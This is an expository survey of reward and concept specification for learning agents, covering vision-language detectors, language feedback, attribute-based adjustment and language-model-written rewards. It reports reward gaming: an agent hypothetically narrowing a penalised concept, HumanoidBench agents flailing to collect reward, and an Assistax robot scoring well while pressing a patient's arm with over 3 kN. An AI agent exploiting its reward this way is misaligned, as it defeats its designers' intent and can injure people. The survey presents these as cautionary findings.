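A designer who trusts a vision-language model can skip the classifier and ask the model "Is the agent in the storage area?" for each image. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) measured how well such models answer similar questions about rendered scenes of coloured blocks and a simulated household in which a robot handles objects such as bowls and books. A template turned each named fact into a question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?"

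The best models were right about the blocks 98% to 100% of the time. In the household, no model exceeded 83%, and GPT-5.2 scored 65%, 76% and 82% on the easy, medium and hard tasks. Even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about whether one thing was next to another, whether something was open and whether the robot could reach it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently improve their results.

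A planning program used the models' answers to work out the robot's actions. Five selected models solved 46% of the block tasks on average, but only 5% of the household tasks. An episode can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can spoil the plan. If errors were independent, a model that was right 98% of the time would get all 120 right in only 9% of episodes.

A detector's mistakes matter less in a reward than in a plan, because one wrong answer changes the reward for only one step. But if the concept is rare, a detector can be accurate overall and still be unreliable. Suppose the agent is in the storage area in 20 of 1,000 states, and a model is right 95% of the time whether the agent is inside or not. It will detect 19 of the 20 states and raise false alarms in 49 of the other 980. More than two thirds of its detections would be wrong, while a program that always answered "no"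 would be 98% accurate. A designer should therefore check a detector separately on states where the concept is true and states where it is false.

Examples can replace some of the explanation a model needs. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) gives a vision-language model three worked examples, each pairing an image with a list of the facts that hold in it. The model then lists the objects in a new image and fills in relations between them, choosing only from the objects it listed. If the relation "on" needs a block and a surface, for example, the model can't put a goal or an invented object in either place. This rules out malformed statements, but the model can still report that the red block is on the blue one when it isn't.

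Azirar and colleagues tested the method with two Gemini 3.1 models and a smaller Mistral model with public weights. A search program that planned with the resulting facts outperformed vision-language models that chose the actions directly. The user supplies the names of the relations and a few examples, which is much less work than providing 303 labels. But a designer needs correctly labelled images to check whether the facts are right in their own setting.

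Training can run to millions of steps, and querying a vision-language model at every one may be too slow or expensive. The designer can instead train a small classifier on a few hundred well-chosen images labelled by the model, as *LICORICE* does. PRESCA's seeds and random walks would help here because they supply positive examples of a rare concept. The user could then spend their time checking a sample of the labels.

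### When the description marks the wrong area

A person telling a robot to keep off an expensive rug is a modern counterpart to the observer's request. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that handles such requests without labels from the user. A pretrained detector finds the described object in the camera image and draws a box around it. The system uses the camera's depth readings to project the box onto the floor, then adds that area to the places the robot must avoid.

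The size of the marked area depended heavily on the wording. In a simulated living room with a workout area in the corner, "floormat and weights" marked an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" marked one 4.04 times the true size, which included most of the room. The descriptions of a rug in a hallway all produced areas of about the right size. A user told only that the robot had understood could not tell that most of the living room was now forbidden, so the designer should display the marked area on a map.

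The system calculates the states from which the robot could no longer avoid the forbidden area, and a safety controller takes over before the robot enters one. The system doesn't convert the request into a penalty, so nobody has to work out how large a penalty would outweigh a shorter route. In both simulated homes, the robot with this controller respected the request. A robot whose planner received the same marked area as a heavy penalty either collided with something or drove across the area.

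In one test, a real robot received the request "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". It went around the tape and took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 seconds for a robot that cut through. In a simulated test, the request came 12 seconds into the trip, too late for the robot to avoid the area completely. Recalculating the safe states took about 3 seconds. These demonstrations cover only a few scenes, so they show that a spoken request can work but not how often it will.

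Some systems use a similarity score instead of a detector. CLIP, an older vision-language model, scores how well an image matches a description. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used it to train simulated drivers, using descriptions of good driving and of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Drivers earned a small bonus for matching the good descriptions. The algorithm adjusted how strongly it penalized collisions based on the average match with the danger descriptions in each round of training.

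With CLIP, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest of three traffic settings. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting and hardly changed in the middle one. Part of the gain in the hardest setting may have come from less driving, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no collision costs but also a very low return, compared with 5.2% without it.

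The descriptions of danger seem to have contributed almost nothing. In a separate racing simulation, Tetteh and Fleming found that no CLIP score rose during the 40 steps before a collision, and that the danger scores had a negligible effect on the collision penalty. A designer who looked only at the result for heavy traffic might have concluded that the agent had learned what "about to crash" looks like. Plotting the score before known crashes would have shown that it did not rise.

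### Concepts that differ from person to person

People can agree on whether the agent is in the storage area, but they disagree about what counts as "close to the door" or "a good place to stop", so no pretrained model can know what a particular user means by these phrases. *SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns such concepts as short programs. The user drives a robot to a place they like and explains why, for example "this is good because it's on the sidewalk and far from the car".

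A language model picks out the objects and relations in the explanation. A pretrained detector can find the sidewalk and the car, but if "far from" is new, the system asks the user what it means and learns that first. The language model then writes a program with blanks for the numbers, such as "good if on the sidewalk and more than __ metres from the car". A solver fills the blanks with values that fit as many of the demonstrations as possible.

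Suppose a user wants to stop close to a door. They approve of places 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres away and reject places at 3.5 and 7 metres. No single limit fits all six answers, but any limit between 5 and 7 metres fits five of them. The system would choose one of those limits and treat the rejection at 3.5 metres as a mistake. But the user could also have rejected that place for another reason, which they can add to the explanation.

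Modak and colleagues tested the programs on photographs of a university campus, comparing the areas each program marked as good with hand-drawn ones. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area that either covers. A program learned from 29 demonstrations of where a robot should pull over in an emergency scored 76% in the part of campus used for training and 74% in a different part. Two image networks trained on 224 labelled images scored 68% and 61% in the familiar part but 56% and 51% in the new one.

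The drop for the image networks suggests that they had partly learned what good places looked like in one location, while the program encoded the user's reasons. But giving 29 demonstrations with a joystick and spoken explanations may take longer than answering several hundred yes-or-no questions. The system also depended on other people's labels, because pretrained models recognized types of ground poorly and the researchers had to train one on their own data.

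In another test, ten people each demonstrated how they liked to arrange objects on a dinner table, once for each of five sets of objects. The system wrote a program for each person, and everyone rated the arrangements from all the programs. Each person rated the arrangements from their own program highest. This suggests that one user's concept may not suit another, at least for matters of taste. A program does make a concept easier to adapt, because a second user who means something different by "close" can change one number instead of starting again.

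Even an ordinary spatial word can need a different definition for each task. In the video game *Kangaroo*, being "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform, while in the diving game *Seaquest*, height doesn't matter. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gets a general definition of "left of" from a language model, and the agent then adjusts that definition during training to earn more reward, without any labelled examples. In simplified versions of three games, these agents did at least as well as agents with hand-written definitions.

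When training adjusts a concept, the agent may play badly if it is held too closely to the general definition, but the concept may stop meaning what its name suggests if the agent is held too loosely. Shindo and colleagues use these concepts to choose actions, but adjusting a concept in the same way would be dangerous if it carried a penalty. The ladder agent could then increase its reward by narrowing "in the storage area" until the cells on its preferred route no longer counted, so a designer should fix the definition before the agent starts training on the penalty.

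## Adjusting behaviour along named attributes

The household robot's owner, who wants it to walk more softly at night, needs a way to ask for more or less of an attribute. A yes-or-no concept, which is enough to keep the robot out of a room, can't specify how softly it should walk.

Guan and colleagues designed their method for preferences like this, which people can partly name. The robot shows the owner a clip of its walk, and the owner answers "softer" or "smaller steps". A program then changes the reward, the robot adjusts its behaviour, and the owner sees a new clip. This repeats until the owner is satisfied. The learned reward covers the part the owner cannot name, such as keeping the walk natural.

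Before an owner can do this, the developer has to teach the system what "softer" means by collecting and labelling clips of varied behaviour. Guan and colleagues offer two ways to turn these labels into an adjustable reward.

### A scale for each attribute

The first method, RBA-Global, puts all behaviour on one scale per attribute. The developer ranks a set of clips by softness and then again by step size. A neural network learns to give the clips scores that reproduce these rankings. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula from preference learning, but to predict which clip is softer rather than which one people prefer.

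A second network computes the reward from the agent's state and a target score for each attribute, such as −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. The behaviour of an agent that maximizes this reward should score close to those targets.

Training the second network requires no additional human labels. A program draws three clips at random and uses the scores of the first as the target. It then labels whichever of the other two has scores closer to the target as better. If the target is (−1.5, 2.0), a clip that scores (−1.0, 2.0) is 0.5 away and is labelled better than one that scores (3.0, 1.0), which is 4.6 away. The network learns from many such triples to reward whatever brings the agent closer to a given target.

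The program finds the right target by binary search, so the owner never has to see a score. Suppose softness runs from −20 to 20. The robot first walks with a target of 0. If the owner says "softer", the next target is 10, and if that is too soft, the next is 5. Four answers narrow the range from 40 points to 2.5. The owner can comment on several attributes in the same round, so the searches for softness and step size can run at the same time.

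### A small change to the last clip

The reward in RBA-Global needs a target for every attribute, so the developer has to fix the list of attributes in advance. The second method, RBA-Local, does not use scales. Its reward takes one attribute, a direction and the clip the user has just seen. The reward is higher for behaviour that differs from that clip by a small but noticeable amount in the requested direction and otherwise stays the same.

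To train the network, the developer supplies pairs of clips in which the second is, for example, slightly softer than the first. The network learns to rank the second clip above others drawn at random from the collection, most of which differ from the first too much or in the wrong way.

A developer can keep adding attributes to this reward, but suitable pairs are harder to find than clips to rank, and people may disagree about what counts as a slight change. The user also needs more rounds, because each answer moves the behaviour by one small step, while the first answer in a binary search moves the target by a quarter of the scale.

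### Twenty targets in four domains

Guan and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated domains with nine attributes in total:

- Walker, a two-legged robot: step size and softness of movement.
- Manipulator, an arm that imitates people lifting objects: speed and unsteadiness.
- Lane-Change, a car on a motorway: sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind when the manoeuvre starts.
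- Snake, a virtual snake that moves by folding and stretching: width of the bends, compression of the body and speed.

Lane-Change uses images as its state, so the methods can work with an input that the user could not write a reward for.

In each domain, the researchers drew 20 random target combinations of attribute strengths that did not appear in the training clips. A trial succeeded if the agent's behaviour came close enough to the target within 500 answers. The tolerance divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels. The table gives the share of successful trials and their average number of answers. "With phrases" means the network received the attribute as an encoded phrase instead of a number in a list.

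| Method | Walker | Lane-Change | Manipulator | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 100%, 3.75 | 95%, 3.95 | 100%, 2.8 | 85%, 4.17 |
| RBA-Global with phrases | 95%, 3.78 | 100%, 3.05 | 100%, 2.5 | 80%, 6.38 |
| RBA-Local | 95%, 5.47 | 70%, 7.07 | 70%, 12.23 | 55%, 6.45 |
| RBA-Local with phrases | 90%, 5.16 | 90%, 5.78 | 80%, 10.75 | 60%, 4.17 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 100%, 84.6 | 100%, 162.3 | 60%, 159.5 | 5%, no average |

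Comparisons succeeded in only one of the 20 Snake trials. They eventually succeeded in every Walker and Lane-Change trial, but the number of answers needed varied widely, with standard deviations of 80 and 184. The researchers had tried to make this baseline strong by having it pick the best behaviour after each answer from a large set produced by the policies behind the training clips, instead of training an agent from scratch.

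The attribute methods still had a large advantage because they started with learned scales for attributes such as softness. With those scales, eight well-chosen comparisons can identify one of 100 walking styles. The comparison method started without them, so it had to learn from the user's answers both what softness looks like and how much of it the user wanted. A version that compared clips along the learned scales might have needed far fewer than 85 answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for learning the attributes first than for having users say "softer" instead of choosing between two clips.

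In Walker, Guan and colleagues simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. They based it on two measurements, the robot's speed and the speed at which its feet land. A developer who has those measurements could use them directly in a hand-written reward. The method is more useful for attributes that people can rank by eye but nobody knows how to measure.

### Where the control gives out

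Both methods failed more often when the target was close to an extreme, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one Walker trial, RBA-Global raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, near the top of a scale that ends at 20. The robot's steps did not get longer, and the binary search then got stuck. In a Lane-Change trial, the car did not leave more room behind it when the steering was very gentle.

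Guan and colleagues traced these failures to the reward network. The scores still followed the measured attributes at the extremes, but the reward has to order behaviours differently for every target, which is much harder to learn than one ordering per attribute. RBA-Local failed differently, sometimes returning the clip it had been asked to change, for example when the user wanted a softer walk from a robot that was taking very long steps.

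Failing at the extremes is a problem because a person who wants quiet at night may well want the softest walk the robot can manage. A developer could include many extreme clips to guard against this, but the experiment didn't test whether that helps.

Fine adjustments were also less reliable. With a tolerance five to ten times stricter, RBA-Global succeeded in 55% to 80% of trials and took about seven or eight answers in the successful ones. Comparisons succeeded in 5% to 35% of trials. RBA-Local unsurprisingly dropped to between 25% and 45%, since its training clips had differed by more than the new tolerance allowed.

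### When the labelling pays for itself

Guan and colleagues found that about 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two attributes. Suppose that labelling a clip takes as much work as answering a comparison. In Walker, n users of RBA-Global then cost 200 + 3.75n answers in total, and n users of comparisons cost 84.6n. The attribute method is cheaper when

n > 200 / (84.6 − 3.75) = 2.47

so it pays for itself by the third user. In Lane-Change, where comparisons took 162.3 answers, it does so by the second.

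But labelled clips can't be counted directly against comparisons, because a comparison is one choice between two clips, while the labels give the order of all 200 clips on each attribute. If the developer rates every clip once for softness and once for step size, that makes 400 judgements, and the method breaks even with the fifth user. Sorting the clips completely by pairwise comparison takes at least 1,245 comparisons per attribute, which would move the break-even point to the 31st user. The network may not need a complete order, and if a program can measure the attribute, ranking the clips requires no human judgement.

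The labelling also falls to the developer, who does it once, while each end user gives about four answers instead of 85. For a company that sells thousands of robots, even the most pessimistic of these figures is small. A laboratory with one robot and one user might never save enough answers to make up for the labelling.

None of this helps a user who wants to change an attribute that isn't on the list. If the developer labelled softness and step size but the user wants the robot to swing its arms less, someone has to label clips for arm swing first. Guan and colleagues tried to avoid labelling by having a network discover attributes on its own. The network grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences and didn't arrange the clips in any meaningful order.

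### Changing the target without retraining

With the earlier method, the agent also has to adapt to a new reward whenever the user changes their mind. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) object that a user who wants a soft walk at night and a brisk one in the morning may have to wait for training each time. They also criticize the method's reward because it scores each step separately, although many attributes depend on a whole stretch of movement.

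The system learns attribute scores from people. Crowd workers watched two clips of a robot and said which was faster, which had the longer stride and which looked more human. "Humanness" is close to the "natural" gait that nobody could define for the humanoid. Here nobody has to define it, because the workers only have to recognize it. A user can then ask for more of it by name. A tacit preference can become an attribute in this way if people roughly agree on it when they see it.

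A second model, a diffusion model, then learns to generate future movements with the requested scores. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in stages until a plausible movement remains. The system generates several candidates, picks the one whose scores best match the request, carries out its first step and plans again. The same model can handle a new request with different inputs. Dong and colleagues report that the system matched requested behaviours and switched between them better than the alternatives in simulated walking and running tasks.

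Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, also remove the fixed list. Their annotators watch two complete attempts at a task, name the qualities they want to judge, such as speed or carefulness, and say which attempt is better in each. A single reward model takes the name of the quality and the video as input. It builds on a pretrained vision-language model, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related without separate labels for each.

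This also makes the annotator's question easier. If one robot folds a pair of shorts faster and another folds them more neatly, it is clear which is faster but not which is better. The annotator then has to answer several questions, rather than one, about each pair of behaviours.

The robot learns to act on requested scores, which a user can change without retraining it. Torne and colleagues report that policies trained this way can combine behaviours that never occur together in the data. In one simulated task, the robot in the training data placed a nut either quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right peg, and the goal was to place it quickly on the right. Across four tasks with a real robot arm and two in simulation, their method beat learning from success alone and learning from ordinary comparisons by 38 percentage points.

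### Feedback in the user's own words

A user may not know which attributes a system has. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watch one clip and type what should change, such as "move farther from the stove".

Their system first learns what such remarks mean from pairs of clips, each with a sentence describing the difference. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each sentence. Training adjusts both so that subtracting the first clip's numbers from the second's gives a vector that points in the same direction as the sentence's. In two simulated robot tasks, the directions agreed for 85% and 83% of new examples.

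To learn a reward, the system adds the numbers that represent the user's remark to those that represent the clip. The sum represents an imaginary clip in which the robot stays farther from the stove. The system treats the remark as a preference for this imaginary clip over the real one. It also assumes that the user mentioned the most important flaw, so the user should prefer this imaginary clip to those that other remarks would have produced, such as one in which the robot moves faster. A user who can ask for more or less of three attributes has six possible remarks, and choosing one conveys up to 2.6 bits, while choosing between two clips conveys at most 1 bit.

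Yang and colleagues tested this with ten people and a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 typed remarks and 20 comparisons, in one order or the other, and rated the robot's best behaviour after every five responses. Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for remarks. Giving remarks, including typing them, also took 11.3% less time than giving comparisons, presumably because people watched one clip instead of two.

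| Participants who found the method | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

More people found comparisons convenient, perhaps because pressing a button takes less thought than composing a sentence. The time per remark also varied more than the time per comparison. The task suited remarks, because the instructions told participants to have the robot avoid the pan and left mainly its speed to their own taste. The study therefore provides little evidence about preferences that people struggle to express.

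In another part of the study, participants kept correcting one behaviour until they were satisfied, for up to ten rounds. Some finished quickly, and others needed many rounds. Yang and colleagues suspect that the robot's 32 recorded movements didn't include what the participants who needed many rounds wanted. The system also has trouble with remarks about objects that weren't in its training data.

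Words can also clarify other kinds of feedback. A user who prefers a clip without the storage area and the broken ladder can say which of the two they object to, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a way to learn from comparisons accompanied by such reasons. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines spoken explanations with physical corrections. A driver who pulls the wheel to avoid a traffic cone also changes the car's position in the lane, and a remark about the cone shows which change the driver intended.

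*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) separates the roles of language and demonstrations more sharply. Users correct in words which features the reward should contain, and their demonstrations determine how much each feature counts. This suits the household robot's owner, who could easily say that noise matters but would find it easier to show than to say how much slower the robot may go to avoid it.

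### Preferences that people forget to mention

People also leave out things they could easily have said. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may not think to tell it to keep away from electronics. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for these unstated preferences in demonstrations.

Their system searches for two demonstrations of the same instruction that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. In one, the user walks the robot straight across a shirt on the floor, while in the other they steer it around a drill. The system describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks which hidden preferences could explain the difference and how likely each is. If one explanation is clearly the most likely, such as "avoid electronics", the system adopts it. If several seem about equally likely, it asks the user.

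GPT-4 then lists the objects that matter under this preference, and the system blanks out everything else in the camera image. The robot learns to imitate the demonstrations from these simplified images, so the method uses no reward function. In the ladder task, a demonstrator who took a detour only on maps where the storage area was in the way would give such a system the evidence it needs.

In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested robots on nine unstated preferences, such as picking ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a hot stove. Robots that used the inferred preference generally did better than those that used the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant for only four preferences.

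The researchers also asked 12 people to state personal preferences, such as a favourite food, both by describing them in a sentence and by editing a list of relevant features. Participants found describing less demanding and much less frustrating, which the researchers admit is unsurprising. Robots trained on the descriptions did better than robots that had to guess the preferences. The researchers took each participant's edited list as the correct answer, so the result means that a short description led to much the same behaviour as the longer list.

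With this method, a real four-legged robot learned to walk around a laptop after seeing only examples of avoiding a drill. The method's failures came mainly from the software that labels objects in the image, which sometimes found an object but couldn't describe it well. Without a good description, GPT-4 could not determine whether the object mattered.

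## Having a language model write the reward

In Peng and colleagues' system, GPT-4 only picked out the objects that mattered to the user. A language model can also write the whole reward function. The user describes the task in a sentence or two, and the model chooses the reward's terms and weights and writes the code. Its first attempt is often poor, so most methods train an agent with that reward, report the result to the model and ask for a better version.

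### Eight rewards for one button

Many of these methods build on the loop in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023):

1. The language model reads the task description and the environment's source code, without any existing reward code. It writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
2. A program discards any that don't run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of the others.
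4. A program scores each agent with a fitness function, a measure of success that the developer supplies.
5. The language model receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training. It writes a new batch based on that reward, and the loop repeats.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, includes a real round of this loop on button-press, a task from the Meta-World collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description. All eight ran without errors, and one agent trained on each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none, so neither a clear description nor working code guarantees a usable reward.

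Eureka kept the best reward, and the model revised it using a record of how its terms, which included "reach", "press" and "center", changed during training. The record helps because a success rate alone doesn't indicate what to change. For example, if "reach" climbs early in training while "press" stays at zero, the agent has probably learned to hover next to the button, so the model can increase the weight on pressing. When Ma and colleagues left out this record, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

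Eureka ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 reward functions. Large batches make it less likely that every program in a round will fail to run. If only one program in four ran, the chance that all 16 would fail is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%.

Eureka's rewards produced better agents than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. On several tasks, Eureka also started from the expert's reward, and the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka wrote unaided. The researchers suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at building a reward from them. The Hungry-Thirsty experiment is consistent with this, since its experts had the right terms but still chose bad numbers.

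### The language model needs names

This approach requires the language model to be able to read the agent's state, even if the user can't. Given only the ladder task's image, the model would find the penalty as hard to write as the observer did, so somebody has to give it source code or a list of named variables.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an expert writes a short Python outline of the robot, the objects and their measurable properties. GPT-4 then writes reward code that uses only these variables, so the code "does not need to handle perception". Its rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. The trained agents relied on the same variables, so to run two of the agents on a real arm, the researchers had to estimate the cubes' positions with a depth camera and a program that finds objects in images.

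The agent can still take pixels as input. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car whose input is four camera images and six sensor readings, or 307,206 numbers in total. GPT-4 wrote the car's reward using named variables such as speed, distance from the obstacle ahead and whether the car had collided. The simulator supplied these variables, as it can for a developer who writes a reward by hand.

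A list of variables may be enough without the full source code. In the 2026 comparison, adding the source code to the model's instructions had no clear benefit, and the strongest of the published methods used a short outline like Xie and colleagues'. For the observer of the ladder task, the list could include the output of PRESCA's storage-area classifier. PRESCA would then supply the missing term, and the language model would choose the size of the penalty.

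A programmer can edit the finished reward term by term, like a hand-written one, but an end user who can't read code would need help.

### When there are only images

If nobody can supply named variables, a model can judge the agent's behaviour directly. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that works on text. The user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples, such as a negotiation they consider versatile. During training, GPT-3 reads a text summary of each episode and answers whether it meets the user's objective, and this answer is converted to a reward of 1 or 0.

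In a game about splitting a sum of money, GPT-3 judged offers accurately from just one example with a short explanation, but accuracy fell by about 32% without the explanation. In a pilot study, ten people rated agents trained for their own objective as a better match than agents trained for a different one. But the researchers had to write a program to turn each episode into text. This is simple for a negotiation, where the state already consists of words and numbers, and much harder for a camera image.

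Vision-language models remove that step because they accept images. The option that needs the least computation is a similarity score such as CLIP's, which hardly responded to approaching collisions in Tetteh and Fleming's racing simulation. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports a similar weakness for robot arms. The score should rise as an expert's demonstration gets closer to completing the task, but it followed that progress only loosely. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model with human feedback, which brings back some of the work the model was supposed to save.

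*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead has the vision-language model compare images. A program picks two images at random from the agent's experience. The model describes how well each achieves the goal, then chooses the better image or reports no difference. A reward model learns from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would from a person's choices.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. It beat similarity scores on all of them, and it also beat asking the same model to rate each image from 0 to 1. When the task was to open a drawer, most of the ratings were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. A comparison can still favour a slightly open drawer over a shut one. On six of the seven tasks, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons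 from the true reward.

Like people, the model made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress. The tests were also easier than they would have been with a real camera. Only the reward model used images, while the agents learned from measured states. In the three robot-arm tasks, the simulator made the arm invisible so that the model's judgments would depend on the objects.

A single image also limits which preferences the model can judge. The reward model could learn to penalize states where the ladder agent is standing in the storage area, because the agent's position is visible in one image. Whether a robot walks softly depends on how it moves from one image to the next, so the model can't judge that from one image.

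*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to images from an existing dataset, then trains the agent on that dataset. The robot doesn't have to try out bad behaviour while it learns, but the dataset must already contain enough varied behaviour. Both methods produce a neural network as the reward, so a designer who can't supply named variables also gives up the readable code.

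### Asking people which result is better

Eureka still needs someone to write a fitness function. If the fitness function for the ladder task counted only deliveries, a reward that sent the agent through the storage area could score highest in every round, even if the user's description ruled that out. A more detailed description might not prevent this.

Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone able to write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. This claim seems too strong for the button task, where it is easy to check whether the button was pressed, but that check gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. The claim is more convincing for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as what counts as good driving or a natural walk, and several methods ask people to judge such behaviours instead of writing a fitness function.

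In Xie and colleagues' method, the user watches a video of the agent after each round of training and types what is wrong, without seeing any code. When a four-legged robot learned to lie down on its back, the comment was "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". The language model rewrote the reward, and the next agent lay the right way up. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to almost 100% in the best case. Weaker initial rewards improved less. The researchers gave these comments themselves, so the tests don't show how well other people's comments would work.

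Ma and colleagues used written feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people a video of this agent and a video of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with feedback, which ran a little slower but with a steadier gait.

REvolve combines comments with pairwise comparisons. The user watches two 30- to 40-second videos, picks the better one or calls a tie, and ticks boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were good or need improvement. Such boxes would let the observer of the ladder task accept the delivery but object to the route, which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow.

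REvolve uses the comparisons to give each reward an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Every reward starts at 1500. If a reward rated 1400 beats one rated 1600, it gains about 24 points, whereas the higher-rated one would have gained only about 8 by winning. GPT-4 then changes one term of a highly rated reward or combines terms from two, taking the ticked boxes into account. REvolve keeps many rewards because one that loses early may still contain a useful term.

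For the driving task, ten people each judged 20 pairs in each of seven generations, or 1,400 pairs. If they watched the videos one after the other, viewing took about 27 hours, far more than for any task in the 2017 experiments, where the clips were much shorter. Each generation also needed about 50 hours of training on 16 graphics processors.

A new group of people then compared the final results:

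| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 |
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 |
| REvolve with an automatic fitness function | 1529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 |
| Eureka with an automatic fitness function | 1411 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 |

The gap between REvolve and Eureka, both with human feedback, implies that people would prefer REvolve's driving about 61% of the time. Hazra and colleagues ran each method only twice, so part of the gap could be chance. REvolve's near tie with the human driver also depends on the setting. In a new environment with busier traffic, a car trained on REvolve's best reward lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all 1,000.

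### Six methods under equal conditions

Researchers usually test these methods with different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them in one framework. It compares six published methods, including Eureka and REvolve, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

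REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently outperformed the rest. But this version of REvolve used the benchmark's scores instead of human preferences, so its lead supports keeping many candidate rewards at once but provides no evidence about asking people for their preferences.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

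- showing the language model four turns of its earlier work
- summarizing the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by how often the agent succeeds at the task
- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most under its own reward, which may not be the final version

With 95% confidence intervals, one or two of the 30 choices would be expected to show an effect by chance even if none had any, so one of the four may be a fluke. But somebody had also expected most of the other 26 to help, including several that were the researchers' own ideas.

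Later revisions improved the reward less than earlier ones. In a separate test, the researchers generated 16 candidate rewards either in one batch or over several rounds with feedback. The two methods performed about equally on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. Feedback helped on three harder tasks, such as inserting a peg, and seemed to do slightly worse on another. A designer with an easy task might therefore do just as well by generating one batch and keeping the best reward.

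The researchers also built two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, by trying 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks. These methods ranked first and second overall, even with those four tasks excluded. ERA-S picks rewards using the benchmark's own measures, while ERA-U uses a vision-language model to observe the agent. ERA-U's result is encouraging for users who have no fitness function, although the researchers used benchmark scores to choose its design.

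### Two people watch the clips

All these rankings are based on the assumption that a high benchmark score means good behaviour. To check this, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the agent completed the task and, in most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table gives the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores.

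| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo (mostly simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (robot caring for a person) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. In Assistax, the raters' scores averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark's averaged 0.24. The raters could see the arm reach the person but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark measures contact, so its scores were probably more accurate.

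In HumanoidBench, the raters' scores averaged 0.10 and the benchmark's averaged 0.33. The benchmark rewards agents for staying upright and moving forward, and the agents collected this reward by flailing. Nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple controllers that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable rewards. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, and any method that used it to pick a winner would also give misleading results.

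The most worrying case came from Assistax, where a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. The robot scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Only two people rated the clips, and both knew the purpose of the study. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips they both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 on 17 clips). The Assistax interval is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. A larger panel could change these correlations considerably.

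It probably wouldn't change the verdict on the nine agents. Of 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. The force on the patient's arm is a measurement and doesn't depend on the raters.

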